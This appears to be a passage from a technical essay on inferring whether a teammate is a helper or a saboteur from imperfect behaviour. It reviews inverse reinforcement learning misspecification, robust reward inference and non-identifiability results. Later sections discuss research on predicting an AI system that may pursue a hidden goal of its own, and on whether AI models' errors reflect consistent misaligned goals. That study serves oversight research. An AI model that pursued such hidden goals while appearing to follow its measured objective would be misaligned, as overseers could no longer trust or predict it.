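| The agent is Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the agent sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| The agent maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness (maximum causal entropy) | No simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus |

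The result in the Boltzmann row supports the earlier examples. A careless helper who picks B 38% of the time still picks A more often, so an observer who assumes the wrong β will eventually learn what she wants. The guarantee doesn't cover someone who has A and B reversed, because she picks B most often.

The same row shows why the extra ways to step aside caused so much trouble. With one way to clear the pot, a cook who blocks it 38% of the time steps aside 62% of the time. If that 62% is split evenly among three directions, each gets about 21%, so blocking becomes her most frequent single action. The guarantee then no longer covers her, although she blocks no more often than before.

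The result also depends on the observer considering every reward function. In the example with the mild hinderer, he considered only a committed helper and someone mildly against the team. The careless helper met the condition in the table, but he hadn't considered the reward function that would have best explained her behavior.

### Wrong discount factors and wrong world models

Skalse and Abate proved in 2022 that if the observer is wrong about the agent's discount factor or transition probabilities, none of the three standard models can guarantee that the observer will correctly infer even the best courses of action. At the time, they expected a nearly correct value to give a nearly correct answer, but they left the question for later work.

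Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how far an inferred reward function is from the true one on a scale from 0 to 1. Two reward functions at distance 0 rank all courses of action the same way, two at distance 1 rank them in opposite ways, and two unrelated ones are about 0.5 apart. Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer's discount factor is wrong by any amount, he can't be sure of inferring a reward function closer than 0.5 to the true one, unless actions make no difference to what happens next.

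Suppose a cook can take a finished dish straight to the window or stop at the garnish station on the way. We add 95 points to her reward for going to the station and subtract 100 for leaving it one step later. If her discount factor is 0.95, the later loss counts as 95 points now, so the two changes cancel and she behaves as before. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.94 counts the loss as 94, so he calculates that the stop has become 1 point more attractive. Scaling up both changes increases this error without limit.

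The observer can't tell from the cook's behaviour whether her true reward function includes this pair of changes. But with his discount factor, the versions with and without the changes can rank her options in nearly opposite ways. Whatever he infers will then be far from at least one of them, however little his discount factor differs from hers.

Skalse and Abate prove the same for a wrong world model, and a single wrong transition is enough. In one of their examples, an agent on a slippery grid tries to go right but slides diagonally two times in three, and otherwise goes straight. A reward of 1 for any step to the right gives an average of 1 per attempt. So does a penalty of 1 for going straight right combined with a reward of 2 for sliding diagonally. An agent that believes the floor is slippery will therefore behave the same under both reward functions. If the floor is actually dry,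 the agent always goes straight, and opposite behaviour is optimal under the two reward functions.

That agent resembles a teammate with a false belief. An observer who knows that the floor is dry, and assumes that she knows it too, can't be sure what she wants. He also has this problem when he uses what he learned in one place to predict her behaviour in another. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which combines the two earlier papers, the ambiguity that remains with a correct model is harmless as long as he uses the inferred reward function in the same environment. In a different environment, the function isn't guaranteed to give the right answers, even if his model of how she chooses is perfect.

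### Why the guarantee and the warnings are both true

Hong and colleagues prove that a small error in the discount factor does little harm under their conditions, while Skalse and Abate prove that any error at all can be disastrous. The results are compatible because they concern different questions.

One difference between Hong and colleagues' experiments and Skalse and Abate's analysis is which reward functions the observer considers. In the experiments, he had to find a single number, either the value of a goal or the position of a landing pad. Skalse and Abate let him consider any assignment of rewards to transitions, including a bonus for visiting the garnish station with a matching penalty for leaving it, which a short list of sensible goals would exclude. They accept that ruling out such reward functions could remove some of their negative results. For instance, if the observer knows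 that only one transition is rewarded, the discount factor no longer affects which behaviour is best.

Hong and colleagues also assume that a single reward function fits the behaviour best. Skalse and Abate object that this is false in most real cases, and their garnish example works because two reward functions fit equally well. They also call strong log-concavity "a rather opaque condition" and say that Hong and colleagues don't establish when to expect it. Hong and colleagues do give the 3 × 3 grid as a counterexample, and they warn that anyone who relies on the bound when the condition fails could make a catastrophic mistake without noticing.

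The third difference, and the one that matters most for teammates, is how they measure distance. With β = 2, someone with a care weight of ρ = 0.01 picks A 50.5% of the time, and someone with ρ = −0.01 picks it 49.5% of the time. The squared difference between the two weights is 0.0004, so confusing these two people is a tiny error by Hong and colleagues' measure. It is the largest possible error by Skalse and Abate's measure, because one person wants their partner to succeed and the other wants their partner to fail.

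Skalse and Abate use the same kind of pair to explain why a small change in the observed behaviour can lead to a bad answer under any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward, including the Boltzmann model. Requiring the reward function to have a certain overall size doesn't help, because most of that size can come from rewards that don't affect any choice, such as a bonus the cook gets whatever she does.

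The warnings are about the worst case, and a single strange reward function is enough to break a guarantee, so they don't show that an observer will usually infer the wrong reward. But considering only a short list of possible goals doesn't by itself solve the problem, because the true goal has to be on the list.

A longer list also has a drawback. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that if an agent has some chance of taking every action, some reward function will always make its behaviour fit the maximum causal entropy model perfectly. One such function sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. If a cook blocks the pot 88% of the time because she is wrong about the soup, this function fits her behaviour perfectly but treats blocking as something she likes.

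An observer who compares one kind of helper with one kind of hinderer can notice when neither fits, but if he considers every reward function, no behaviour of this kind will look odd to him. The 2025 paper selects a single reward function by adding a condition, such as fixing the reward for doing nothing at zero. It also notes that this reward function may not match what the agent wants if the agent doesn't choose in the assumed way.

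### What the bound implies about good and ill will

Hong and colleagues don't discuss care weights, but a short derivation extends their bound to the sign of ρ. If a teammate's true care weight is ρ and the observer infers the opposite sign, his estimate must be off by at least |ρ|, so the squared error is at least ρ². Markov's inequality limits how often a quantity that is never negative can exceed a given level, by dividing its average by that level. Combining it with the bound from Hong and colleagues gives

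chance of inferring the wrong sign ≤ 2·KL / (c·ρ²)

Suppose a teammate in the two-action example values A over B by ρ points. An observer who assumes β = 2 then expects her to pick A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2ρ)). If he considers only values of ρ between −1 and 1, then c = 0.42. The table applies the formula to five teammates who all have ρ = 1. The last column shows the value of ρ the observer would settle on after watching for a very long time.

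| Teammate | How often she picks B | KL | Limit on the chance of a wrong sign | ρ he settles on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 0% | 0.13 | 60% | 1 |
| Slightly careless (true β = 1.5) | 18% | 0.017 | 8% | 0.75 |
| Careless (true β = 0.5) | 38% | 0.22 | 1.04, so no limit | 0.25 |
| Has a bad habit | 70% | 0.92 | 4.4, so no limit | −0.42 |
| Has A and B reversed | 88% | 1.52 | 7.3, so no limit | −1 |

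A probability can't exceed 1, so the last three figures guarantee nothing. The lack of a guarantee is correct for the teammate who has A and B reversed, because the observer will conclude that she is hostile. The theorem applies to her because she meets the log-concavity condition, but it allows a large error when the observer's model is very wrong.

The limit is too high for the first three teammates in the table. The observer will eventually get the sign right for the careless helper, although the formula doesn't guarantee it. The formula even allows a 60% chance of misjudging someone who never makes a mistake, because KL divergence doesn't show whether she was more or less helpful than expected.

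The formula also gives a weaker limit if he considers a wider range of attitudes. If ρ can be anywhere between −2 and 2, c falls to 0.07, and the limit for the slightly careless helper rises from 8% to 47%. People who care a great deal choose almost the same way as people who care even more, so it is hard to tell from their behaviour exactly how much they care.

The bound is least useful for people with mild attitudes, because ρ² is in the denominator. If ρ = 0.1, the observer expects a helper to pick B 45% of the time, and the bound guarantees nothing once she picks it about 48% of the time. When ρ is near zero, a tiny error in his model can reverse the sign he infers, as Skalse and Abate's example with two nearly indifferent agents suggests.

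Even a reliable limit on sign errors wouldn't be enough to calculate the rate of false accusations, because that rate also depends on how common saboteurs are, how much evidence the observer demands and how long he watches before acting.

### Working out the worst case for a particular decision

An observer can work out how much the remaining uncertainty matters for the decision he has to make, instead of relying on a general bound. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose a way to do this in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. The observer first identifies every reward function compatible with what he has seen. He then works out the largest loss each possible decision could bring under any of these functions, and picks the decision for which that loss is smallest. If even that loss is too large, he hasn't learned enough from the behaviour, and he needs other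 evidence or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

Their method can also allow for an imperfect agent without assuming any particular pattern of mistakes. The observer only has to assume a limit on how much value the agent loses compared with the best she could do. In the two-action example, suppose she picks B 88% of the time, and he wants to know how much more she values A than B, on a scale from −1 to 1.

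If he allows her to lose up to 0.9 points per choice, she could be anything from a saboteur who is nearly always right (−1) to a devoted helper who is nearly always wrong (1). His safest estimate is 0, which could be off by 1 point in either direction. If he allows a loss of at most 0.5, the range narrows to −1 to 0.57. His safest estimate is then −0.22, which is on the hostile side and could still be off by 0.78.

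Lazzati and Metelli tested their algorithm only in a small illustrative experiment, and the accuracy of the answer depends on the limit the observer sets on the helper's losses. If he sets it too low, he rules out a devoted but confused helper from the start. Unlike a single best guess, though, this approach lets him see how much of his suspicion comes from what she did and how much from his assumption about how badly an honest person could do.

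## Observer models that allow for honest error

An observer can measure, rather than guess, how badly an honest teammate could do by watching her on tasks where he knows what she wants. He estimates β from her mistakes on those tasks and uses that value when her goal is in doubt. More ambitious methods let β vary with the situation, alert the observer when none of his explanations fits her behavior, or learn the pattern of her mistakes from examples.

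### Fitting β to the teammate

Ghosal and colleagues tested the simplest repair, fitting the rationality parameter β to each person, in gridworld simulations. They gave each simulated person four calibration tasks with known reward functions, collected five responses for each, and chose the β that made the responses most probable. They then inferred unknown reward functions using this fitted β, a default β of 1, or an oracle model that matched exactly how the person chose. They scored each method by how much reward a robot would lose by acting on the inferred reward function instead of the true one.

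When the simulated people made Boltzmann errors, the fitted β did about as well as the oracle, and much better than the default if the people were very unreliable. The researchers then gave the simulated people systematic biases. Fitting β still beat the default for myopia and for extremal bias (caring about the best moment rather than the total), though it often fell well short of the oracle, and it didn't help at all for optimism.

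The best-fitting β for an optimist changed a lot from one reward function to another, so a value measured on the calibration tasks didn't carry over. For a myopic person it stayed about the same, but a stable β wasn't always enough to identify the reward function. With extreme myopia, the Boltzmann formula described the behaviour well, but about equally well under every reward function, so the observer couldn't tell which was the true one.

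Ghosal and colleagues also ran a small study in which seven people demonstrated routes using deliberately slippery controls and chose between pairs of routes. Fitting β improved what the program learned from the demonstrations but made little difference for the choices, which people got nearly right anyway. In the simulations, choices between two options were more informative than demonstrations when β was low. If a cook is very unreliable, an observer may therefore learn more by asking which of two outcomes she prefers than by watching her work, provided she answers honestly.

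In the two-action example, fitting β works well for the careless helper. She picks B 38% of the time on tasks where the observer knows she wants A, so he estimates β at about 0.5, which is correct. The helper who has A and B reversed picks B 88% of the time on the same tasks. A β of zero fits this better than any positive value, so the observer concludes that she acts at random and that he can learn nothing from her actions. He will therefore never accuse her of hostility, even if she becomes hostile.

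The result is worse if the calibration tasks don't reveal the cook's mistake. If she is wrong only about soup, the observer may estimate a β of 2 from her salads and omelettes. He then applies that β to the soup, and after she has blocked the pot three times, he is 80% sure that she is hostile.

### A different β for different situations

Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the single β with a function β(s), which can be high at the salad station and low at the soup pot. The probability of a path through the states then becomes

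P(path) ∝ exp(−Σ β(s) · cost(s)), with the sum running over the states on the path

The observer now has to distinguish carelessness from half-heartedness separately in every state. If a cook performs badly at the soup pot, the observer can't tell whether the cook is unreliable there or doesn't care about soup. Lerner solves this by watching several people and assuming that they all want the same thing and differ only in where they are unreliable.

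The evidence so far is one gridworld example, in which the program recovered the settings of simulated agents built to follow the model. Lerner planned to use recordings of 88 people playing Overcooked but reports that the attempt produced no results.

Because the method assumes that the cooks share a goal, it also can't test whether one of them is hostile, which is what a suspicious observer wants to know. It has to treat a saboteur as someone who wants the orders to go out but is unreliable near the pot. Even for an honest cook, a low β only marks her actions at the pot as uninformative and doesn't represent the belief that makes her stand there.

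### Noticing that no explanation fits

An observer can also keep the same list of explanations and check how well the best one fits. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, illustrate this with a cook who might be making fried eggs, boiled potatoes or chicken soup. If she peels potatoes and fills a pan with water, her behaviour is inefficient for eggs but makes sense for potatoes. If she heats the oven, her behaviour makes no sense for any of the three, and the observer can tell this without knowing which dish she wants to make.

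Their *rationality measure* turns this into a number:

RM = the highest value, over all candidate goals g, of (cost of the cheapest plan for g) / (cost of the cheapest plan for g that includes the actions observed so far)

It equals 1 if the actions belong to a best plan for at least one goal, and falls towards 0 as they become wasteful for every goal. The observer uses it to set β:

P(g | actions) ∝ exp(−β · extra cost for g), with β = RM^k

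The extra cost is the cost of the best plan for g that includes the observed actions, minus the cost of the best plan that leaves out at least one of them. The constant k sets how quickly confidence falls. Suppose that the best plan for soup takes 10 steps, that soup will take 20 given what the cook has already done, and that the ratio of these two numbers is no higher for any other dish. RM is then 0.5, and with k = 2, β drops from 1 to 0.25.

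Masters and Sardina compare this with a widely used formula by Ramirez and Geffner, in which β is fixed. They prove that if an agent wastes the same amount of effort with respect to every goal, the older formula gives the leading goal a higher probability. In one example, an agent heads straight for one of three goals and then keeps circling back to the same spot. By the tenth visit, the probability of the leading goal has risen from 42% to 48% under the older formula with β = 0.1, but fallen from 98% to 34% under the new one, almost an even split among the three.

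Masters and Sardina mention that a low score can come from deliberate deception, real irrationality, or costs that the observer didn't anticipate. They suggest using low confidence to flag possible deception, and a very low score to trigger extra surveillance. A study they cite gives this some support, because people asked to draw a deceptive path usually drew very inefficient ones. But a confused cook who wanders between the stations would trigger the same surveillance. A saboteur who goes straight to the pot and stands in front of it would avoid it, with a perfect score of 1.

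### Treating β as confidence in the model

Robotics researchers have used a similar idea to keep machines from misinterpreting people. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) consider a small drone that has to avoid someone walking across a room. If she swerves around a coffee spill that the drone doesn't know about, her path looks irrational. The researchers interpret β as a measure of how well the drone's model explains her movements, and leave open how rational she is. The drone assigns probabilities to about ten values of β and updates them by Bayes' rule after every step. When lower values become more probable, the drone predicts a wider range of movements and gives her more room. It also gradually discounts old observations, so its confidence in the model can recover.

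The researchers tested this on 48 recorded walks by 16 people, with a simulated drone flying through the same space. They compared the drone that updated β with drones whose β was fixed at 0.05 or at 10. All three did about equally well when they knew the walker's goal and there was no spill. With the spill, the drone that updated β almost always kept a safe distance and arrived sooner than the others. When the walker headed for a destination the drones didn't know about, the drone that updated β kept about the same distance as the others but finished several seconds faster.

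The drone only has to stay out of the way, so it can respond to a poor model by being cautious. An observer who wants to know the person's goal has to estimate β and the goal together. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) does this for a robot arm that carries a cup to a table. The robot considers three things a person might care about: smooth movement, keeping the cup near the table, and keeping it away from a laptop. For each combination of these, it finds the β that best explains the person's demonstration. The overall size of the reward function is fixed so that the β values can be compared.

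The robot inferred the right goal, with the highest β, from a perfect simulated demonstration of keeping the cup near the table. It also inferred the right goal from a real person's noisier demonstration, but with a lower β. Another simulated demonstration aimed to keep the cup away from the person's body, a goal that wasn't on the robot's list. The robot then spread its probabilities almost evenly over all the listed goals, with β at its lowest values.

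Bobu and colleagues use this pattern as an alarm that goes off when the most likely β is below a chosen threshold for every goal. In a joint task, the robot can then stop and ask what the person meant. If the robot is only accepting occasional corrections, it can ignore those that none of its known goals explain. In their example, a person pushes the robot's arm to keep a mug upright, but the robot's model includes only distance from the table. With a fixed β, the robot learned a false preference about the table and began to oscillate. With an estimated β, it mostly ignored the pushes. It still didn't learn to keep the mug upright, because a low β doesn't identify the goal missing from the model.

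### How the check changes a verdict

The same alarm would help the observer who assumed β = 2. He became almost certain that a teammate with a bad habit was hostile, although she chose B in 14 of 20 actions and neither of his explanations fitted that pattern.

Suppose he considers four values of β: 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. He starts by treating them as equally likely for both helpers and hinderers, and keeps his 1% prior on hostility. He expects a competent teammate of either kind to have a β of about 2, so he sets the alarm to go off if the best-fitting β is below 1.5 for both helper and hinderer. The table shows what he concludes after 20 actions that match each teammate's usual behaviour.

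| Teammate | Bs in 20 | Probability of hostility, β fixed at 2 | Probability of hostility, β estimated | Best β if she is a helper | Best β if she is a hinderer | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable helper | 2 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 2 | 0 | No |
| Careless helper | 8 | under 0.001% | 0.4% | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| Helper with a bad habit | 14 | over 99.99% | 9% | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Helper with A and B reversed | 18 | over 99.99% | 95% | 0 | 2 | No |

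For the teammate with the bad habit, estimating β lowers the probability of hostility from near certainty to 9%. Most of the drop comes from the possibility that she is a helper who acts at random, which explains 14 Bs far better than the possibility that she is a reliable helper. The alarm also indicates that neither explanation is good. The observer should therefore report that his model doesn't describe her, and find out more before he relies on the 9% or any other figure.

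Without the alarm, he would still reach the wrong conclusion if he watched for long enough. A hinderer with β = 1 picks B 73% of the time, close to her actual 70%, and no helper on his list picks it more than half the time. After 60 actions at the same rate, he would put the probability that she is hostile at 65%, and it would still be rising. If he had set the alarm's threshold at 0.75, a hinderer with β = 1 would have counted as a good enough explanation and the alarm would not have gone off.

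It also goes off for the careless helper, whom he was already right to trust. He then has to ask a question or two, which does much less harm than a false accusation.

The alarm fails for the helper who has A and B reversed, because she makes the same choices as a reliable hinderer. The observer becomes 95% sure that she is hostile and gets no warning that anything is wrong with his model. The rationality measure fails in the same way if delaying the soup is one of the candidate goals, because standing in front of the pot delays it efficiently. These checks detect behaviour that doesn't fit any goal on the list, but a cook's false belief can lead her to act in a way that fits a goal she doesn't have.

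Bobu and colleagues describe this limit in general terms. A robot can sometimes explain a person's behaviour fairly well even when her real goal is not among those it considers, and it then wrongly attributes the mismatch to a little noise in her actions. They expect this to happen more often as the list of possible goals grows, and suggest collecting more varied behaviour until no single goal on the list explains all of it. In the kitchen, the observer could watch the cook at other tasks. If she helps everywhere except at the soup pot, a general wish to hinder no longer explains her behaviour, although a wish to sabotage only the soup still would.

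### Learning how people go wrong

To excuse a false belief, an observer needs a model that includes it. He could write the model by hand, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did with their short-sighted planners, but he might choose the wrong bias. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. An observer who attributes her lateness to a weakness for immediate rewards might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night, and that deleting her draft would please her by letting her do it again. Chan and colleagues found that a roughly correct model of a bias often works better than the Boltzmann formula, but this observer's model has the wrong kind of bias.

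Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias from data, using a neural network that predicts what a person would do given a map and a reward function. In one version, they trained it on tasks where they knew the person's reward function. They then kept the network fixed and, for each new task, adjusted the reward function until the predicted behaviour matched what the person did. The approach requires the person to plan the same way on similar tasks.

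Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the network was only an approximate planner, and its errors outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person usually did better. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, observers would need to combine data with what psychologists know about human biases.

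They also tried learning the bias and the rewards together, with no known rewards. Without further assumptions, the program can't distinguish someone who pursues a goal well from someone who pursues the opposite goal as badly as possible. They therefore pushed the network towards near-optimal planning. That is sensible for most people, but it leads the program to classify the cook at the soup pot as a hinderer, because her actions fit either a competent hinderer or a helper who does the reverse of what she should.

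### Training directly on known goals

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train a network to predict rewards from behaviour instead of modelling how people plan. Their training examples pair behaviour with the rewards behind it. One part of the network condenses a few recorded attempts into a summary of the task, and another uses this summary to predict the reward in any state.

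With unlimited data, the predictions provably converge on the average reward given the observed behaviour, which is the best any method could do with the same evidence. Nobody has to know what people's biases are, but the proof assumes that the network is flexible enough to represent the right answer, that training finds the best settings, and that people behave the same way once the network is in use as they did in the training examples.

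Schwarzer and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm, using 1,280 training tasks with 100 recorded attempts each. They scored it by how close the arm got to the goal after training on the inferred rewards, where 1 means reaching the goal and 0 means getting no closer.

| Task and behaviour observed | Inferred rewards | True rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a point, after seeing an arm circle the wrong place | 0.93 | 0.96 |
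| Pick up and place an object, after seeing an arm circle the wrong place | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Pick up and place an object, after seeing only a gesture towards the goal | 0.82 | 0.90 |

Standard methods that imitate the behaviour, or assume it is nearly optimal, scored zero or less on all three. In another test, the arm reached for a point displaced from the goal, in the extreme case the goal's mirror image. The method still did nearly as well as possible when the right point could be inferred from the wrong one. It also matched or beat the known-rewards method of Shah and colleagues in every condition of their gridworld benchmark.

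The mirror-image case is the robotic equivalent of a helper with A and B reversed. This method can get it right because the training examples include the true goals, but those examples can take a lot of work to collect. With only 80 tasks and 100 labelled states per task, the score fell to 0.50 for reaching and 0.02 for picking and placing. The inferred rewards could also be badly wrong in situations that the labelled states didn't cover, and a robot trained on those rewards sometimes exploited the errors.

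For teammates, the training set would have to include known saboteurs as well as known helpers, in realistic proportions. Suppose it contains 94% informed helpers, 5% helpers with A and B reversed and 1% hinderers, as in the earlier example. After ten Bs in a row, the best possible estimate of the chance of hostility is 17%. But the method predicts an average reward, so its output would be a care weight of about 0.67, the average of five devoted helpers and one committed hinderer. That looks like a teammate who is slightly less keen than usual, and an observer who saw only this number wouldn't know that there was a one-in-six chance of sabotage. The guarantee also doesn't cover a saboteur who changes her behaviour to resemble the honest mistakes in the training set.

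*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) trains a program for each possible goal to imitate people who were pursuing it, then picks the goal whose imitator comes closest to the new behaviour. For example, suppose someone always walks to the grocery store through a park. If she sets off in the other direction, she is probably going to work, even though the store is just as close that way. In a simulated version with two goals, the method identified the goal perfectly after seeing 20% to 40% of the route. A method that learned the best routes for itself scored between 0.3 and 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect, about the same as guessing. With six goals and inefficient routes, the best imitator scored 0.84 after 30% of the route, against 0.57. The biases were artificial, and the method assumes that the true goal is one of the candidates.

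An imitator trained on many people can also average their mistakes together. If the observer trains one imitator on all the helpers in the earlier example, it will pick B about 16% of the time, the average of many helpers who rarely pick B and a few who nearly always do. If he uses that figure as the chance that any helper picks B at each step, four Bs in a row raise the probability of hostility from 1% to 91%. If he instead keeps the mistaken helpers as a separate group, the probability with the same data is 17%.

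## Why behaviour alone cannot separate a saboteur from a clumsy partner

An observer who treats mistaken helpers as a separate category never becomes sure that a teammate is hostile, however often she picks B. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that neither collecting more data nor preferring the simplest explanation is enough to tell a hostile teammate from a mistaken one.

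### Good plans for one goal, bad plans for the opposite

They treat a person's behaviour as the product of two hidden things, her reward function and her *planner*. The planner turns a reward function into a *policy*, a rule for what to do in every situation. All her skill, bias and confusion belong to the planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann then assume that the observer knows exactly how the environment works and knows her whole policy. He can already predict everything she will do, so he would learn nothing by watching her for longer. He only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

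Any reward function will fit. For each one, there is a planner that ignores it and produces her policy anyway, so her behaviour rules out no goal at all. A planner that ignores goals is easy to dismiss, but there is also a more awkward construction. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite:

(−p)(R) = p(−R), and therefore (−p)(−R) = p(R)

If p plans as well as possible, −p plans as badly as possible. A cook who steps aside whenever her colleague needs the pot may be a helper who plans well, or a saboteur who always picks the action that least serves her own goal. If she always blocks the pot instead, she may be a competent saboteur, or a helper who always picks the least helpful action.

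Someone who wants to act on another person's behalf can't rule out a large loss by hedging. Whatever he does, some reward function fits the other person's behaviour and makes his loss at least half the largest possible loss.

A preference for simple explanations does not rule out the helper who gets everything backwards, even though she sounds contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. Turning the competent saboteur into the backwards helper takes only two minus signs, so the two programs have nearly the same length. Their proof assumes a programming language in which basic operations like this one are short. Someone could invent a language that gives the true explanation the shortest description, but only if they already knew which explanation was true.

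The simplest explanation may even be a bad one. "She likes exactly what she does" is very short once her policy is known. A realistic account needs many details about her biases, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue from examples that the realistic account is probably longer, but they offer this only as a conjecture. The two minus signs are enough to cause the confusion between good and ill will, even if the conjecture is false.

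### What the observer has to add

To tell a saboteur from a clumsy partner, an observer has to add assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable planning. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and no amount of observation can supply them. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

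If the observer assumes that people plan almost optimally, as Shah and colleagues did, he mistakes the cook who is wrong about the soup for a saboteur. Assuming that people plan sensibly given what they believe would be fairer, but he then has to work out her beliefs as well as her goal.

Economists have studied this problem for decades as dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys their work alongside that of computer scientists. In the models it covers, behaviour reveals only the differences between action values, and each action value depends on both what the agent wants and what she expects to happen. By the survey's formula, an agent with ten states and two actions has 211 unknown numbers describing her rewards, beliefs and discount factor, while complete knowledge of her behaviour provides only ten numbers from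 which to infer them.

A small calculation shows what this means for a teammate. Suppose the second cook's care weight is ρ, and she believes that blocking the pot changes the chance of a good order by d. To her, blocking is then worth ρ × d more than stepping aside. If she blocks 88% of the time and β = 2, the observer can work out that

ρ × d = 1

This equation fits both a helper with ρ = 2 who thinks blocking raises the chance by half and a saboteur with ρ = −2 who thinks blocking lowers it by half. The partner's behaviour determines only the product of ρ and the believed change in the chance, which stays the same when both factors change sign.

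If the observer knows one factor, he can calculate the other. Economists usually assume that beliefs are correct, which they call *rational expectations*. If blocking really does halve the chance of a good order, this assumption makes the cook a saboteur by definition. The assumption can be hard to notice. Some newer methods learn from recorded outcomes without estimating what the agent believes, and Rawat and Rust warn that these methods still implicitly assume rational expectations.

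If we know someone's goal, we can instead infer their beliefs from their behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server cares only about winning the game. With further assumptions about the form of the beliefs, they could infer from the direction of the serves how each player thought direction affected the chance of winning. They attribute the players' suboptimal choices to distorted beliefs. That is reasonable for most professionals, but if someone had paid a player to lose, researchers using the same method would mistake his deliberately poor serves for the result of distorted beliefs.

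A third option is to watch the teammate in different environments. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments with sufficiently different dynamics can reveal an agent's rewards up to a constant. The proof assumes that the agent understands both environments. Suppose blocking the pot helps in a second kitchen, perhaps because a draught would otherwise cool the soup. An informed saboteur blocks in the first kitchen and steps aside in the second. A helper who always thinks blocking is useful blocks in both, so the observer can tell her apart from the saboteur. But a helper who gets the effect of blocking backwards in each kitchen behaves exactly like the informed saboteur, and a saboteur who hasn't noticed the draught blocks in both kitchens, like the helper with the fixed belief.

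Variation therefore helps when the observer knows something about how beliefs depend on circumstances. Rawat and Rust note that relatively little work has yet examined whether people choose badly because they can't optimise or because their beliefs are wrong.

### What a good record can predict

An observer who can predict what a teammate will do may not need to know what she believes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how far an observer can predict the behaviour of an AI system that pursues a known measure of success and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where he has watched it.

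In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. It has learned how often each one works at each level of blood pressure. Some patients then start taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two world models match all the earlier data but give different success rates for these patients. In one, the first treatment works for 20% of them and the second for 80%. In the other, the first works for 80% and the second for 40%. An observer can't tell which model the AI has learned, so he can't predict which treatment it will choose.

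He can still learn something from the data. Before seeing any, he could say only that the second treatment's advantage, in the AI's view, was between −1 and 1, and the data narrow this to between −0.4 and 0.8. Watching the AI in several environments can narrow it further, sometimes enough to rule out an action. But if the AI learns that the environment has changed, and neither it nor the observer knows how, the observer can't rule out anything.

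These ranges hold only if the AI pursues the known measure of success. Suppose it instead has its own goal, which is met at least 90% of the time when a patient does well by the known measure. The range then widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If the observer cannot assume any relationship between the two goals, the range goes back to between −1 and 1. A teammate's record of good work is therefore evidence about what she will do in a new situation only if the observer assumes that her real goal is related to the work.

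Bellot and colleagues also found that an observer cannot tell from the AI's behaviour whether it believes its decisions are fair to different groups. The observer can infer only approximately how much harm the AI thinks it does compared with a default choice.

### Every excuse is also cover

Suppose a group of honest cooks have a false belief that leads them to act exactly as a group of saboteurs do. An observer who judges people only by their behaviour will accuse both groups at the same rate. If he catches 90% of the saboteurs, he also accuses 90% of the honest cooks. If he adds the false belief to his model and so accuses fewer of the honest cooks, he will accuse fewer of the saboteurs by the same proportion.

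The rarer an observer thinks an innocent misconception is, the less it protects either saboteurs or honest cooks from suspicion. If he puts hostility at 1% and the misconception at 0.1%, his suspicion can reach 91%, so he may mistake an honest cook who has the misconception for a saboteur.

Refusing all excuses would be no better, since honest people do have false beliefs. But the observer should prefer excuses that imply something he can check, because they are harder for a saboteur to exploit. "She thinks the soup is raw" implies that she will behave normally at the salad station and leave the pot once she sees that the soup is done, while "She gets confused" would fit almost any behaviour.

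### Consistent mistakes

It is tempting to look for purpose in consistency, because accidents vary and someone with a plan keeps working towards the same end. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, developed a way to measure how consistent an AI model's errors are. They usually ran the same model on the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

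Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same error every time and 1 if its errors have no consistent direction.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on exam questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. Difficulty didn't fully explain this, because longer attempts at the same question or coding task were substantially more incoherent than shorter ones but about equally successful. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be less consistent, although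 that trend was noisy.

The researchers conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, it is more likely to cause something like an industrial accident than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They tested models from 2025, which newer models have surpassed. The measure also needs a known right answer, so it is hard to apply to open-ended work.

Even if measured perfectly, consistency would be poor evidence of motive. In the two-action example, each B counts as an error of 1 and each A as 0. For a teammate who picks B a fraction q of the time, the total error is q, the squared bias is q² and the variance is q(1 − q), so her error-incoherence is 1 − q.

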